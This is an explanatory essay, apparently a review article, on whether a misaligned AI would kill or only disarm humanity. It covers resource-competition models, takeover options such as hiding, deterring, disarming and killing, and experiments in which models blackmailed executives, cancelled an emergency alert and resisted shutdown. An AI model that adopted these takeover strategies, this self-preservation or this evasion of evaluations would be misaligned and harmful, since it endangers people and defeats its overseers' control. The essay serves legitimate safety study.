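One doubling every five years is roughly the pace the IEA projects up to 2030. The table illustrates how large the gaps are and does not forecast that growth will continue. It also compares electricity with total energy, much of which power stations and engines lose as heat.

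The row on waste heat is an example of the AI's growth ruining something people need. Almost all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. If machines released 2,000 TW, about a hundred times humanity's current energy use, the heat would average 3.9 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface. That is close to the extra warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The AI could reach this level without taking any power stations from people.

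This applies to energy from nuclear reactors, from fuel, or from satellites that beam power down. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. But they need land, so an AI that relied on them would instead compete with people for the land used for farms and towns.

In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano writes that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect. He thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a much more important danger than an AI covering up the Sun.

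### A model of indifference

An AI with no interest in people would not necessarily leave them alone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to show why.

They divided the universe into regions. At each step the AI chooses an action in every region, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones, which it can then spend anywhere. Its score is the sum of a score for each region's final state:

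*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The AI is indifferent to a region if the score for that region is the same whatever happens there. Suppose humans live in such a region. Let *u* be the most the AI can score in all the other regions without taking anything from the human one, and *v* what it could score there with the extra resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal plan takes resources from the human region if three conditions hold:

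- The AI has a way of extracting the resources that returns everything it uses and produces something more. They call this a "cheap lunch".
- The extraction needs only resources that the AI's plans for other regions leave free.
- The extra resources help, so that *v* is greater than *u*.

A similar result holds if the AI cares somewhat about the human region. If the best and worst states of that region differ by Δ in the AI's score, the AI will still take resources whenever *v* is greater than *u* + Δ. Suppose the solar AI can score 100 without a town's farmland and 103 with it. It will use the farmland if it is indifferent to the land's state, or if that state can change its score by up to 2. If the state can change its score by 5, the theorem no longer applies, and the AI may leave the farmland alone.

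In a toy example called the "Bit Universe", each region is a row of ones and zeros. The AI can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, and can spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. It wants as many ones as possible in every region except the human region, which it is indifferent to. If the other regions contain at least as many zeros as the human region has bits, the AI destroys everything in the human region except possibly one bit. If it does care about the human region, it still turns some zeros there into ones and destroys the remaining zeros. In neither case does it preserve the pattern that the inhabitants wanted.

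The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its conditions. In the model, taking resources means any action that yields new ones, which could include buying electricity from people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an AI would trade if that were the easiest way to get resources, but they think this is likely only if the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

A war would not count as a cheap lunch if it destroyed some of the AI's machines. The model's AI also knows exactly what each action will do, so it never risks defeat. The model therefore assumes much of premise 9, that an AI would gain more than it lost by taking things from humans. But it does show that premise 9 is the one to argue about, because an AI's indifference does not protect people once it would lose little enough by taking from them.

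### Is there enough elsewhere?

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that an AI can take resources from both space and the Earth, so it has a reason to spare the Earth only if stripping it uses more resources than it provides. They estimated that the Earth would provide about 10 million joules of sunlight per square metre of land each day, plus 100 million joules of chemical energy stored in plants and other living matter.

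On those figures, all the living matter on land holds about 1.5 × 10²² joules. That would meet humanity's present energy use for 25 years, so it could be very valuable to an AI confined to the Earth. But the Sun gives off the same amount in 40 millionths of a second, so an AI that had already surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would gain almost nothing by burning the forests.

Such an AI could kill everyone without touching the forests, because the Earth would freeze if the collectors blocked its sunlight. From the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius *R* at a distance *d*, so it receives this share of the Sun's light:

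π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The AI could therefore spare the Earth by giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy, provided the gap in its collectors followed the Earth around its orbit. If the AI kept a whole ring clear instead, it would give up about 4 parts in 100,000, which is still very little.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argued that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because it is a tiny share of the Sun's output. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 without some reason beyond being able to afford it. Likewise, an AI that let sunlight through to Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted, and would do so only if it valued something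 on Earth that needed sunlight. Yudkowsky also doubted that people could obtain the sunlight through trade, which a later section considers.

Commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* pointed out that Arnault does give money away. By one estimate he has given about $100 million to charity, a share of his fortune more than a million times larger than Earth's share of sunlight. Defenders of the analogy replied that he gives to causes he chooses, and that an AI might prefer many other causes to humanity. Others thought the comparison with a gift was wrong, since people would be asking to keep sunlight they already had.

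Yudkowsky's narrow point still holds despite these objections. If the AI gives no weight to people and runs no risk by blocking their light, the size of the Solar System will not protect them. But the less energy the AI would give up by sparing them, the weaker its preference for their survival needs to be. If it valued energy in proportion to the amount, a preference for human survival worth one part in a billion of everything it wanted would be enough.

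Christiano thinks preferences this small will often decide whether an AI spares humans. People spend more than a trillionth of their resources on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they don't believe in, and he expects many AIs to have similarly messy preferences. Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

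A slight preference could also have bad results. One commenter imagined an AI willing to pay a dollar for a person's survival while dismantling the Earth for materials, when air and a place to live would cost much more than that. Another worried that an AI might care a great deal about a distorted version of humanity, such as people locked in a state of constant pleasure. Christiano adds that an AI might particularly want to turn the Earth into a data centre, or might dislike humans.

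The AI might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, notes that the Sun contains most of the matter within four light years of the Earth. In theory, a computer's maximum speed depends on its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. An AI seeking as much computation as possible might therefore take the Sun apart, and it would then have to give people artificial light and heat if it wanted them to live. Their bodies would not need much power. Yudkowsky estimates that a human body uses 100 watts, which comes to 0.8 TW for eight billion people, but growing their food would take far more energy in light than the food contains.

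### How much does the AI want?

Suppose the AI already collects all of the Sun's energy except the Earth's share. Taking that share carries a small risk of losing everything, perhaps because another powerful AI might object. How much risk the AI should accept depends on how it values energy. In the table, *E* is the energy it collects, in TW, and 19 TW is humanity's present use.

| The AI's goal | Value of energy *E* | It should spare the Earth's sunlight if the risk is above |
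|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, with every extra unit worth the same | *E* | 1 in 2 billion |
| Unbounded, with diminishing returns | ln(1 + *E*/19) | 1 in 67 billion |
| Bounded, approaching a maximum | *E*/(*E* + 19) | 1 in 44 billion trillion |
| Already satisfied | constant | zero |

For an AI with a bounded goal, taking the Earth's sunlight would be worthwhile only if doing so were almost perfectly safe. Even an AI with an unbounded goal should hold back if it saw a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. But if an AI saw no risk at all, it would take the sunlight in each of the first three cases.

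An AI with the same bounded goal can have much more to gain from taking resources while it has few. Under the formula in the third row, an AI with the 0.055 TW that data centres use today would achieve 0.3% of the most it could ever achieve. Taking over all human energy use would raise that to 50%. Diminishing returns therefore offer people little protection while the AI is confined to the Earth and has few resources, though at that stage it would probably also be less able to win a fight.

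Some goals can be fully satisfied with limited resources. If the solar AI only had to produce a fixed amount of electricity, it would have no use for the farmland once it had enough panels. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed agents that "satisfice", meaning they accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would stay like this. An AI that tried to minimize its effort might find it easiest to build another AI to do the work, and the second AI's goal might have no limit. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same worry.

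Yudkowsky also argues that companies would not be content with an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped to the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He expects training on harder and harder problems to produce systems that persist when they meet obstacles. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer to obtain a hidden piece of text. A fault in the test kept the computer from starting, so o1 found an exposed control system, used it to start a new copy of the computer and had the copy print the text.

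But o1's persistence isn't evidence that it would seek unlimited resources, since more computers would not have helped it once it had the text. Yudkowsky compares advanced AI with Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn, but a commenter pointed out that some other game-playing programs don't behave this way. KataGo, which plays the board game Go, will pass when it estimates that another move would not improve its chance of winning, even if it could still gain territory. Training a system to succeed can therefore produce one that stops once it has succeeded, at least in a game that clearly defines success. A task such as curing cancer has no such obvious stopping point.

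An AI whose goal is satisfied could still see humans as a threat. If it cares only about the probability of meeting that goal, it may spend any leftover resources protecting itself from humans.

### What would it cost to wait?

An AI could avoid most competition with people by building slowly on Earth and expanding mostly in space. Whether it would depends partly on how much it would lose by waiting. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth fit for people would delay a very capable AI by about a month, and that killing them would add between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion to its eventual resources.

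Even a patient AI loses something by waiting, because the expansion of the universe is steadily carrying distant galaxies out of reach. If the resources it could reach shrank evenly over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it about 8 parts in a trillion of them, which falls within Christiano's range. The solar AI has only fifty years, so a month is one six-hundredth of its time, a share about 200 million times as large. An AI in a hurry may also have no time to develop industry in space, so the Earth's land and power stations would matter more to it.

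If AIs compete with each other, even a short delay could put one at a serious disadvantage. If two AIs each double their industrial capacity every month, one that pauses for a month to protect farmland ends up with half the capacity of the other. A two-day pause leaves its rival about 5% larger, which might decide a war between them. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage too quickly for a long struggle over resources. That AI would then have no rival, and could pause for a month for people's sake while losing very little, if it had any reason to.

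## Would an AI need to kill people, or only to disarm them?

An AI could have a reason to stop people from interfering without having a reason to kill them. If the solar AI learns that the engineers will replace it in a month, it could hide a copy of itself, move to computers they don't control, or argue that they should keep it. It could also threaten them with a power cut, lock them out of every system they could use to stop it, or try to kill them.

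| Option | What the AI gains | What it gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Nobody has a reason to attack it | It can't use its abilities openly, and people will trust it less if they find it |
| Leave | Distance from the people who could stop it | It loses their power stations and chip factories, and they can still build a rival |
| Persuade | Safety, along with people's help | They may refuse, or change their minds later |
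| Deter | People have a reason to leave it alone | The threat reveals some of its strength and may frighten them into attacking |
| Disarm | People can't stop it even if they want to | It has to keep watch on them indefinitely |
| Kill | Nobody is left to interfere | It loses people's labour, and any survivors will be enemies |

An AI could combine these options, for instance by hiding until it was strong enough to disarm people. A weak AI couldn't leave, because it would have to build and repair machines somewhere else.

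### What killing adds to disarming

Suppose an AI has already disarmed humanity, but people still have a 1% chance of making it lose everything, perhaps by training a rival in secret. Suppose also that killing them all would cut the risk to 0.1%, since other dangers would remain. If everything the AI could achieve is worth 1, sparing people is worth 0.99 and killing them is worth 0.999, so killing them gains the AI 0.9% of what it could achieve.

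Now let *h* be the value of living humans to the AI, and *c* the extra cost of killing them, both as shares of the stakes. Killing is better only if

*h* + *c* < 0.009

An AI would therefore spare people if their survival made up 1% of everything it wanted, or if killing them would reduce what it could achieve by 1%. The value *h* could come from people's usefulness to the AI as well as from kindness. For an AI that disliked people, *h* would be negative.

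| The AI's position | Risk of defeat if it disarms people | Risk of defeat if it tries to kill them | Killing is better if *h* + *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately powerful, and able to kill nearly everyone quickly | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Moderately powerful, and likely to leave many survivors | 20% | 30% | never, unless it wants people dead |
| The example above | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Overwhelmingly powerful | 1 in a billion | 0 | 1 in a billion |

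An AI could also reduce the risk by guarding people more closely. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that several superintelligent guards for each person would need little energy compared with the person's body. If the guards used as much power as the people, they would need about 0.8 TW, or 4% of the energy humanity uses. An AI confined to the Earth might not think it worth using that much energy to avoid a 0.9% loss. If an AI collected the Sun's whole output, the guards would use about two parts in a quadrillion of it, so killing people would save almost no energy.

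### Half-measures and reprisals

Disarming people takes time, and they may notice before it is finished. An AI that seized half of the world's data centres would leave its opponents with the other half, and they would now know that it was hostile. Salib and Goldstein left limited attacks out of their model for this reason. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs, and that killing most people early would make the rest of its plan more predictable.

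But an attempt to kill everyone could also fall short. An attack that killed 99.9% of people would leave eight million survivors with every reason to fight rather than bargain. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that human extinction would be harder to cause than many people assume.

According to The Sociable, a technology news site, RAND researchers listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, access to key physical systems, the ability to deceive people and avoid detection, and the ability to operate without human maintainers. An AI that only wants to be safe could achieve that with less. It wouldn't have to find people in every isolated village, because they couldn't train a rival AI.

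In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and the comments on it, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks an AI could often build up its power gradually, and that mass killing along the way would then only add uncertainty and provoke a stronger response. He gives the example of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which AIs kill much of humanity at the end of their takeover. He says the killing makes almost no difference to their chances of taking over by that point.

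Greenblatt also pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Commenters objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI would not. He replied that some countries get their income from minerals and need very few of their citizens. Another commenter answered that such regimes hold back from killing them because they fear sanctions. An AI that still needed human workers would have a similar reason for restraint until machines could do the work.

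### Soares's argument

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, published in 2023, Soares set out to explain why an AI would kill people if it were completely indifferent to them. He left aside whether an AI would be indifferent. His argument has six steps:

1. Burning plants and animals for energy would let an AI work slightly faster and so reach more galaxies.
2. Larger sources of energy elsewhere don't change this, because the AI can use those too.
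3. Even if the AI never touched the Earth, people would freeze once it had taken the Sun's light.
4. People who have built one superintelligence could build another. Killing them would be easier than making everything the AI owns safe from a rival, and easier than watching them all closely enough to stop them. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asked.
5. Trade would not save people, because a sufficiently capable AI could turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needs no payment.
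6. People would therefore survive only if the AI cared about them, and nobody knows how to make it care.

Soares illustrated the fifth step with farm animals. The number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and many of the remaining horses are alive because people enjoy having them. Cows are still common because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful, though laboratory-grown meat may change that.

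People are a threat only in the fourth step. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought a superintelligence's own successors would be a greater threat to it than anything people built, and another replied that it could face both threats at once.

The fourth step also compares killing with only two alternatives. Another commenter suggested a third, destroying human technology, since eight billion people without computers or factories would not build a superintelligence any time soon. This would disarm people without the AI having to hunt them down, but many would still die, because most people depend on worldwide supply chains for food and medicine. Destroying only the chip factories and large data centres would remove most of the danger of a rival superintelligence and do much less harm.

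Christiano, replying to Soares, put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He feared war between AIs, AI preferences that conflicted with human survival, and a weak AI that killed many people while taking over. The weak AI might kill people because they did not back down when it threatened to, or because it had no other way to be sure of controlling them. He considered each of these causes more likely than an AI killing people for resources out of pure indifference.

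Christiano mainly objected that even a tiny preference for human survival could outweigh what an AI would gain by killing people. Soares agreed that his own argument also has to assume that the AI doesn't care about people at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected such an AI to replace people with a version it liked better, which he counted as killing them.

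### Can an AI manage without people?

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dying within the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too. Its computers need electricity, and people run the power stations and make and fit the spare parts. The AI's processors would last about five to seven years. Replacing them would take one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, and much of the knowledge involved is held only by engineers who learned it on the job.

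A clever enough AI might work out how to do all this itself, but AI Impacts argued that it couldn't be confident of succeeding without practice, and that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. Good robots wouldn't solve the whole problem either. Most people have hands that could do a chip engineer's work, but they would still have to learn how.

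In the example above, an AI with no other reason to spare people would have to be more than 99.1% sure that it could maintain itself before killing them made sense. Its reliance on human labour would therefore protect people well as long as it seriously doubted that it could replace them. AI Impacts limited the argument to AIs with long-term goals, because an AI that didn't care about the distant future might not mind being doomed. Such an AI would also have less reason to seize power.

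An AI's need for people to supply electricity probably protects them more than its need for people to make chips. If the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, about two thirds of it was less than a year old when the year ended. An AI that killed everyone then could have kept most of its processors running for at least four years, if it could power and cool them. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay complained that it didn't consider how an AI might solve such problems, for example with partial fixes. The commenter accepted that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

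*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) addresses this question by proposing a milestone, self-sufficiency, which AI would reach when a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thought this could plausibly happen within five to ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, said in a debate with her that it might never happen (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). They disagreed partly about how well robots can work and how much of industry depends on skills that nobody has written down.

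Automation would weaken this protection well before AI became fully self-sufficient. If machines did 99% of the work, an AI would still need some people, but it would have no economic reason to keep the rest. The AI might not need to practise in secret either, because companies already have commercial reasons to automate factories, mines and power stations, and would do much of the testing. Cotra has described a later stage, at which people would be worse than useless at every physical task and every country would depend on a fully automated military. AI systems could then easily take over if they wanted to.

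Dependence on human labour is therefore more likely to delay killing than to rule it out. An AI with a goal that extends over billions of years would lose little by waiting ten years for better robots. For the solar AI, ten years is a fifth of its fifty years, but it could keep running the panels with the engineers' help while it waited.

### Reasons to let people live

Once an AI no longer needed workers, people's survival would depend on whether it valued them for other reasons. Greenblatt estimates that sparing them would probably delay an AI by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its eventual resources, which is close to Christiano's estimate. An AI that cared very slightly about people might therefore spare them, though it might not preserve the Earth. Moving people into shelters while machines ruined the planet would take fewer resources than preserving it, and scanning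 their brains and keeping them only as software would take fewer still.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a slight share of one's resources on it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI could likewise enjoy having people around and still prefer an extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant caring enough to give up a tiny share of whatever one has. He added that even people with fairly utilitarian views would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

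The dispute is about how *h* changes as more galaxies come within an AI's reach. If the AI's concern for people is worth a fixed share of the stakes, *h* stays the same, but if it is worth a fixed amount, *h* shrinks towards zero as the stakes grow.

Another commenter imagined turning one person, plus a hundred times that person's weight in supplies, into the most powerful computer that physics allows. In one second, it would do as much computing as all of today's computers could do in three billion years. But the same amount of matter for each of the world's eight billion people would add up to only about three parts in a hundred million billion of the Sun's mass.

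An AI might also spare people because it had learned not to harm those who already exist. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought an AI trained on human culture could plausibly acquire such a norm. The AI could follow it without thinking that humans are the best use of their atoms. The norm would equally protect a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, and it would give the AI no reason to create people. Others replied that this is a very specific thing for an AI to want. Greenblatt answered that people give some weight to the wishes of weaker beings, although nobody designed them to. His critics said that humans are only one example, and that minds formed differently may want different things.

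Current language models often write as though they care about people. Soares doesn't think this is much evidence that they do, because a system can predict what a caring person would write without caring itself. The commenter who raised the point replied that once these models have learned to predict text, developers train them further, which makes them favour some answers over others.

People could also be valuable to an AI as a source of information. If it killed everyone, it could no longer observe a human society or ask people questions that it thought of later. Extinction can't be undone, so an AI that was unsure whether it would ever want to study people would have a reason to keep some alive. But a few thousand people, or a collection of brain scans, might be enough for research, so this is a better argument that an AI would spare some people than that it would spare billions.

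A more speculative reason for restraint is that someone more powerful might be watching, or might turn up later. Aliens who cared about humans might reward an AI that had kept them alive. Christiano suggested that humans who had kept control of their own AI could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that had apparently defeated humanity couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. Greenblatt thinks deals of this kind are more likely than kindness to keep people alive. These deals include acausal trades, in which two parties that can't communicate each do something for the other because they predict that the other will do the same.

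But unknown observers might want different things. A commenter compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which says that one should believe in God in case God rewards belief. The wager has trouble if there might be several gods with conflicting demands. Similarly, some aliens might trade for a free human civilisation, while others might prefer a zoo or a set of unaltered copies. An AI that didn't yet know who was out there could store brain scans and still be able to trade with most of them. Soares thinks an AI might plausibly sell such scans to aliens, but he doesn't think this is what people mean when they ask whether it would leave them alone.

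The comparison with other species is also relevant to whether an AI would kill people or only disarm them, because it suggests that misaligned AIs would mostly cooperate with people or avoid them. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, and they swim away from jellyfish rather than trying to exterminate them. On this view, greater ability doesn't make extermination more likely, because it also makes avoidance and cooperation easier. People and ants could do useful work for each other if they could communicate, and an AI could talk to people.

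Greater ability alone doesn't determine which option an AI would choose, but it makes some options easier to a greater degree than others. Bees are safe partly because people have no cheap substitute for them, and a more capable AI could more easily replace human labour. Avoidance also works best when each side can go somewhere the other doesn't need, and although people can leave the water, they can't leave the Earth if an AI's factories make it uninhabitable.

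### How many people would die?

Greenblatt made a rough estimate based on many of these considerations. If misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, he would expect about half of the people then alive to die and would put the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He counted people as dead if an AI scanned or altered them against their will and they would consider that as bad as death.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
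|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable or uses up what people need | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| Killing helps AIs take or keep power, or failed attempts kill people | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| AIs want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The figures for the second cause assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to about a quarter. In the remaining three quarters of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly 25% of humanity to the expected deaths, bringing the total to about half.

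His estimate for industrial expansion depends mainly on whether AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or through trade. He put the chance of this at 85%. He allowed about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that AIs would have the motivation and that it would be enough.

He described three ways it could fail. An AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that any that slowed down would risk losing. Or an AI might never get around to acting on such a minor priority, as often happens with people and organisations. He thought a stronger motivation could overcome some of these problems.

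A reader of Redwood Research's post agreed with the structure of this argument but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10% to 15%. Replacing the 85% estimate with that figure lowers the chance that a small motivation would save people from industrial expansion from about 70% to about 10%. Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

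He called his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He also doubted that the exact numbers should change what anyone does about AI, since people would lose control of their future even if the AIs let everyone live.

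## Do today's AI systems harm people who threaten to stop them?

In experiments published since 2025, language models have blackmailed fictional executives, kept working after a shutdown notice, and killed other agents in a simulation to take their energy. These tests are the closest anyone has come to checking the threat and resource arguments on real systems. But they put no real person in danger, and most of the results have more than one plausible explanation.

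Such an experiment can show a model's disposition, or what it tends to do in a certain situation. It may also give clues to the model's motive and to its capability, or whether it could do the same thing successfully in the real world. The threat argument is that AIs harm people because people could stop them. A model that harms people for some other reason may be just as dangerous, but its behavior doesn't confirm that argument.

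### Blackmail and a locked server room

The best-known experiment began as a safety test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which worked for a fictional company and could read its emails. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the model found emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested models from many developers in similar scenarios.

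Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, but Anthropic had left it few other ways to avoid replacement. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real deployments usually offer better alternatives. According to premise 5 of the threat argument, an AI has reason to attack only after considering any peaceful way of staying safe. The scenario removed most of those ways, so the 96% figure is weak evidence of how often a model would choose blackmail if it could also complain to the board.

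Anthropic also tried to test the threat of replacement without a conflict of goals. In one version, the model had no explicit goal, and the emails said its replacement would have exactly the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to the result quoted by a commenter beneath Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), a post about a different set of tests.

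The threat argument does not predict that a model would resist being replaced by a successor with the same goals. Models that did resist gave various justifications in their written reasoning. Some barely considered the replacement and reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be a mistake. Others doubted that the new model had the same priorities. A few simply asserted that self-preservation was critical, or made up an ethical rule that permitted it. Anthropic thought the resistance probably came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

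*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes the study as finding that competing goals could also lead models to act against the company. If either a threat or a goal conflict can produce the behaviour without the other, the behaviour isn't simply a response to the prospect of being stopped.

In the most extreme scenario, the executive in charge of shutting the model down was trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels. An automatic alert had gone to the emergency services, and the model could cancel it. The software developer Simon Willison reports that most of the models did so in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4 cancelled the alert 65% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 22% of the time.

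The study called this scenario "highly improbable". The scenario combined a conflict of goals with a threat of replacement, so we can't tell from the rates which of them mattered. It also made killing unusually easy, because the model could kill by canceling an alarm, without planning an attack or obtaining a weapon. Premise 4, that the AI has some means of acting against people, was therefore true by design.

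### Where the blackmail rates stand now

The 2025 figures don't apply to Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test.

Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and that later safety training failed to remove it. Nearly all of that safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools such as email, so it did little to prepare the model for a job where it could act on its own.

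Some remedies worked much better than others. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining opportunities to commit sabotage or protect itself, the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when Anthropic rewrote the answers so that the AI also reasoned about its values. A far smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised a human facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

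These results count against premise 6 (that nothing in an AI's goals or training weighs heavily enough against the harm), at least for current models in these situations. It is harder to tell how far they extend beyond the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after training on scenarios similar to the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

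Models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first Claude model with a perfect score, but Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing tests because the model often said that it was in a test. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the report published alongside the model, that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies (quoted by Willison).

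*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran into a similar difficulty when it repeated the blackmail scenario and another in which the model could send confidential files to a competitor. Every model clearly refused to send the files. In the blackmail scenario, the length limit cut off some answers partway through what looked like a refusal. Both scenarios have been public since 2025, which may have helped the models recognise them. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less familiar tests.

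### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a much simpler test. In the version of the study that Thorstad describes, they asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message said that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

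Palisade then told the models in advance to allow a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when Palisade told it to comply even if this interrupted its task. It fell to 2% when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind, suspected the models were confused about what the user wanted, because the user had asked for answers to all the problems but had also, in effect, asked the models to stop before giving them. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions. They counted anything other than immediate acceptance of shutdown as a failure, even an attempt to save the answers first, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Palisade's.

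| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it accepted the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no mention of shutdown until the notice arrives | 7% |
| The same, with a warning that a shutdown may come and an order to allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with the news that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
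| The original instructions, but with the shutdown after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. A model that refused 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of complying in all 1,000. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three sets of conditions, in 500 runs each.

The fourth row matters most for the threat argument. The shutdown in the original test only interrupted a task, but the one in the fourth row would have ended the model's existence and put a newer model in its place. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had a strong aversion to being replaced, this version of the test was the most likely to reveal it.

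Gemini's written reasoning suggested another source of confusion, which was whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. This question came up in 33% of the failures under the original instructions and in 89% of the fewer failures that remained after the advance warning. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compared the model's position to that of a player in an escape room who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game. The player might reasonably assume that the announcement is another puzzle.

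They did not claim to have ruled out a mild preference for staying on. In their test, Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well than their own instructions, so small changes in wording had large effects. They concluded that the test was too noisy to measure such a preference, and that it gave better evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions than of models pursuing their own goals. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to finish tasks.

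A commenter accepted the data but thought ambiguity was the wrong explanation. On this view, the models do work out that a shutdown would keep them from finishing, which is the reasoning behind premise 2, but they currently give more weight to a clear order. Training on longer and harder tasks could change that. One of the two researchers replied that the test was evidence only of models resisting shutdown to finish a particular assignment, not of a lasting tendency to protect themselves in every situation.

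The commenter doubted that this difference would make anyone safer, arguing that an AI that concluded in each new task that it should avoid shutdown would be just as hard to stop as one with a permanent wish to survive. The researcher thought the first kind of AI would be considerably easier to stop, because a user who can set an AI's goal can also tell it to put obedience first. That reply seems right for the models in these tests, which had short-term goals set by the user. It wouldn't help with the AI in premise 1, whose long-term goal didn't come from the prompt.

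Thorstad adds that nobody would have been significantly harmed in Palisade's test, that it used only one kind of task, and that only Grok 4 kept resisting at high rates after being plainly told not to. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

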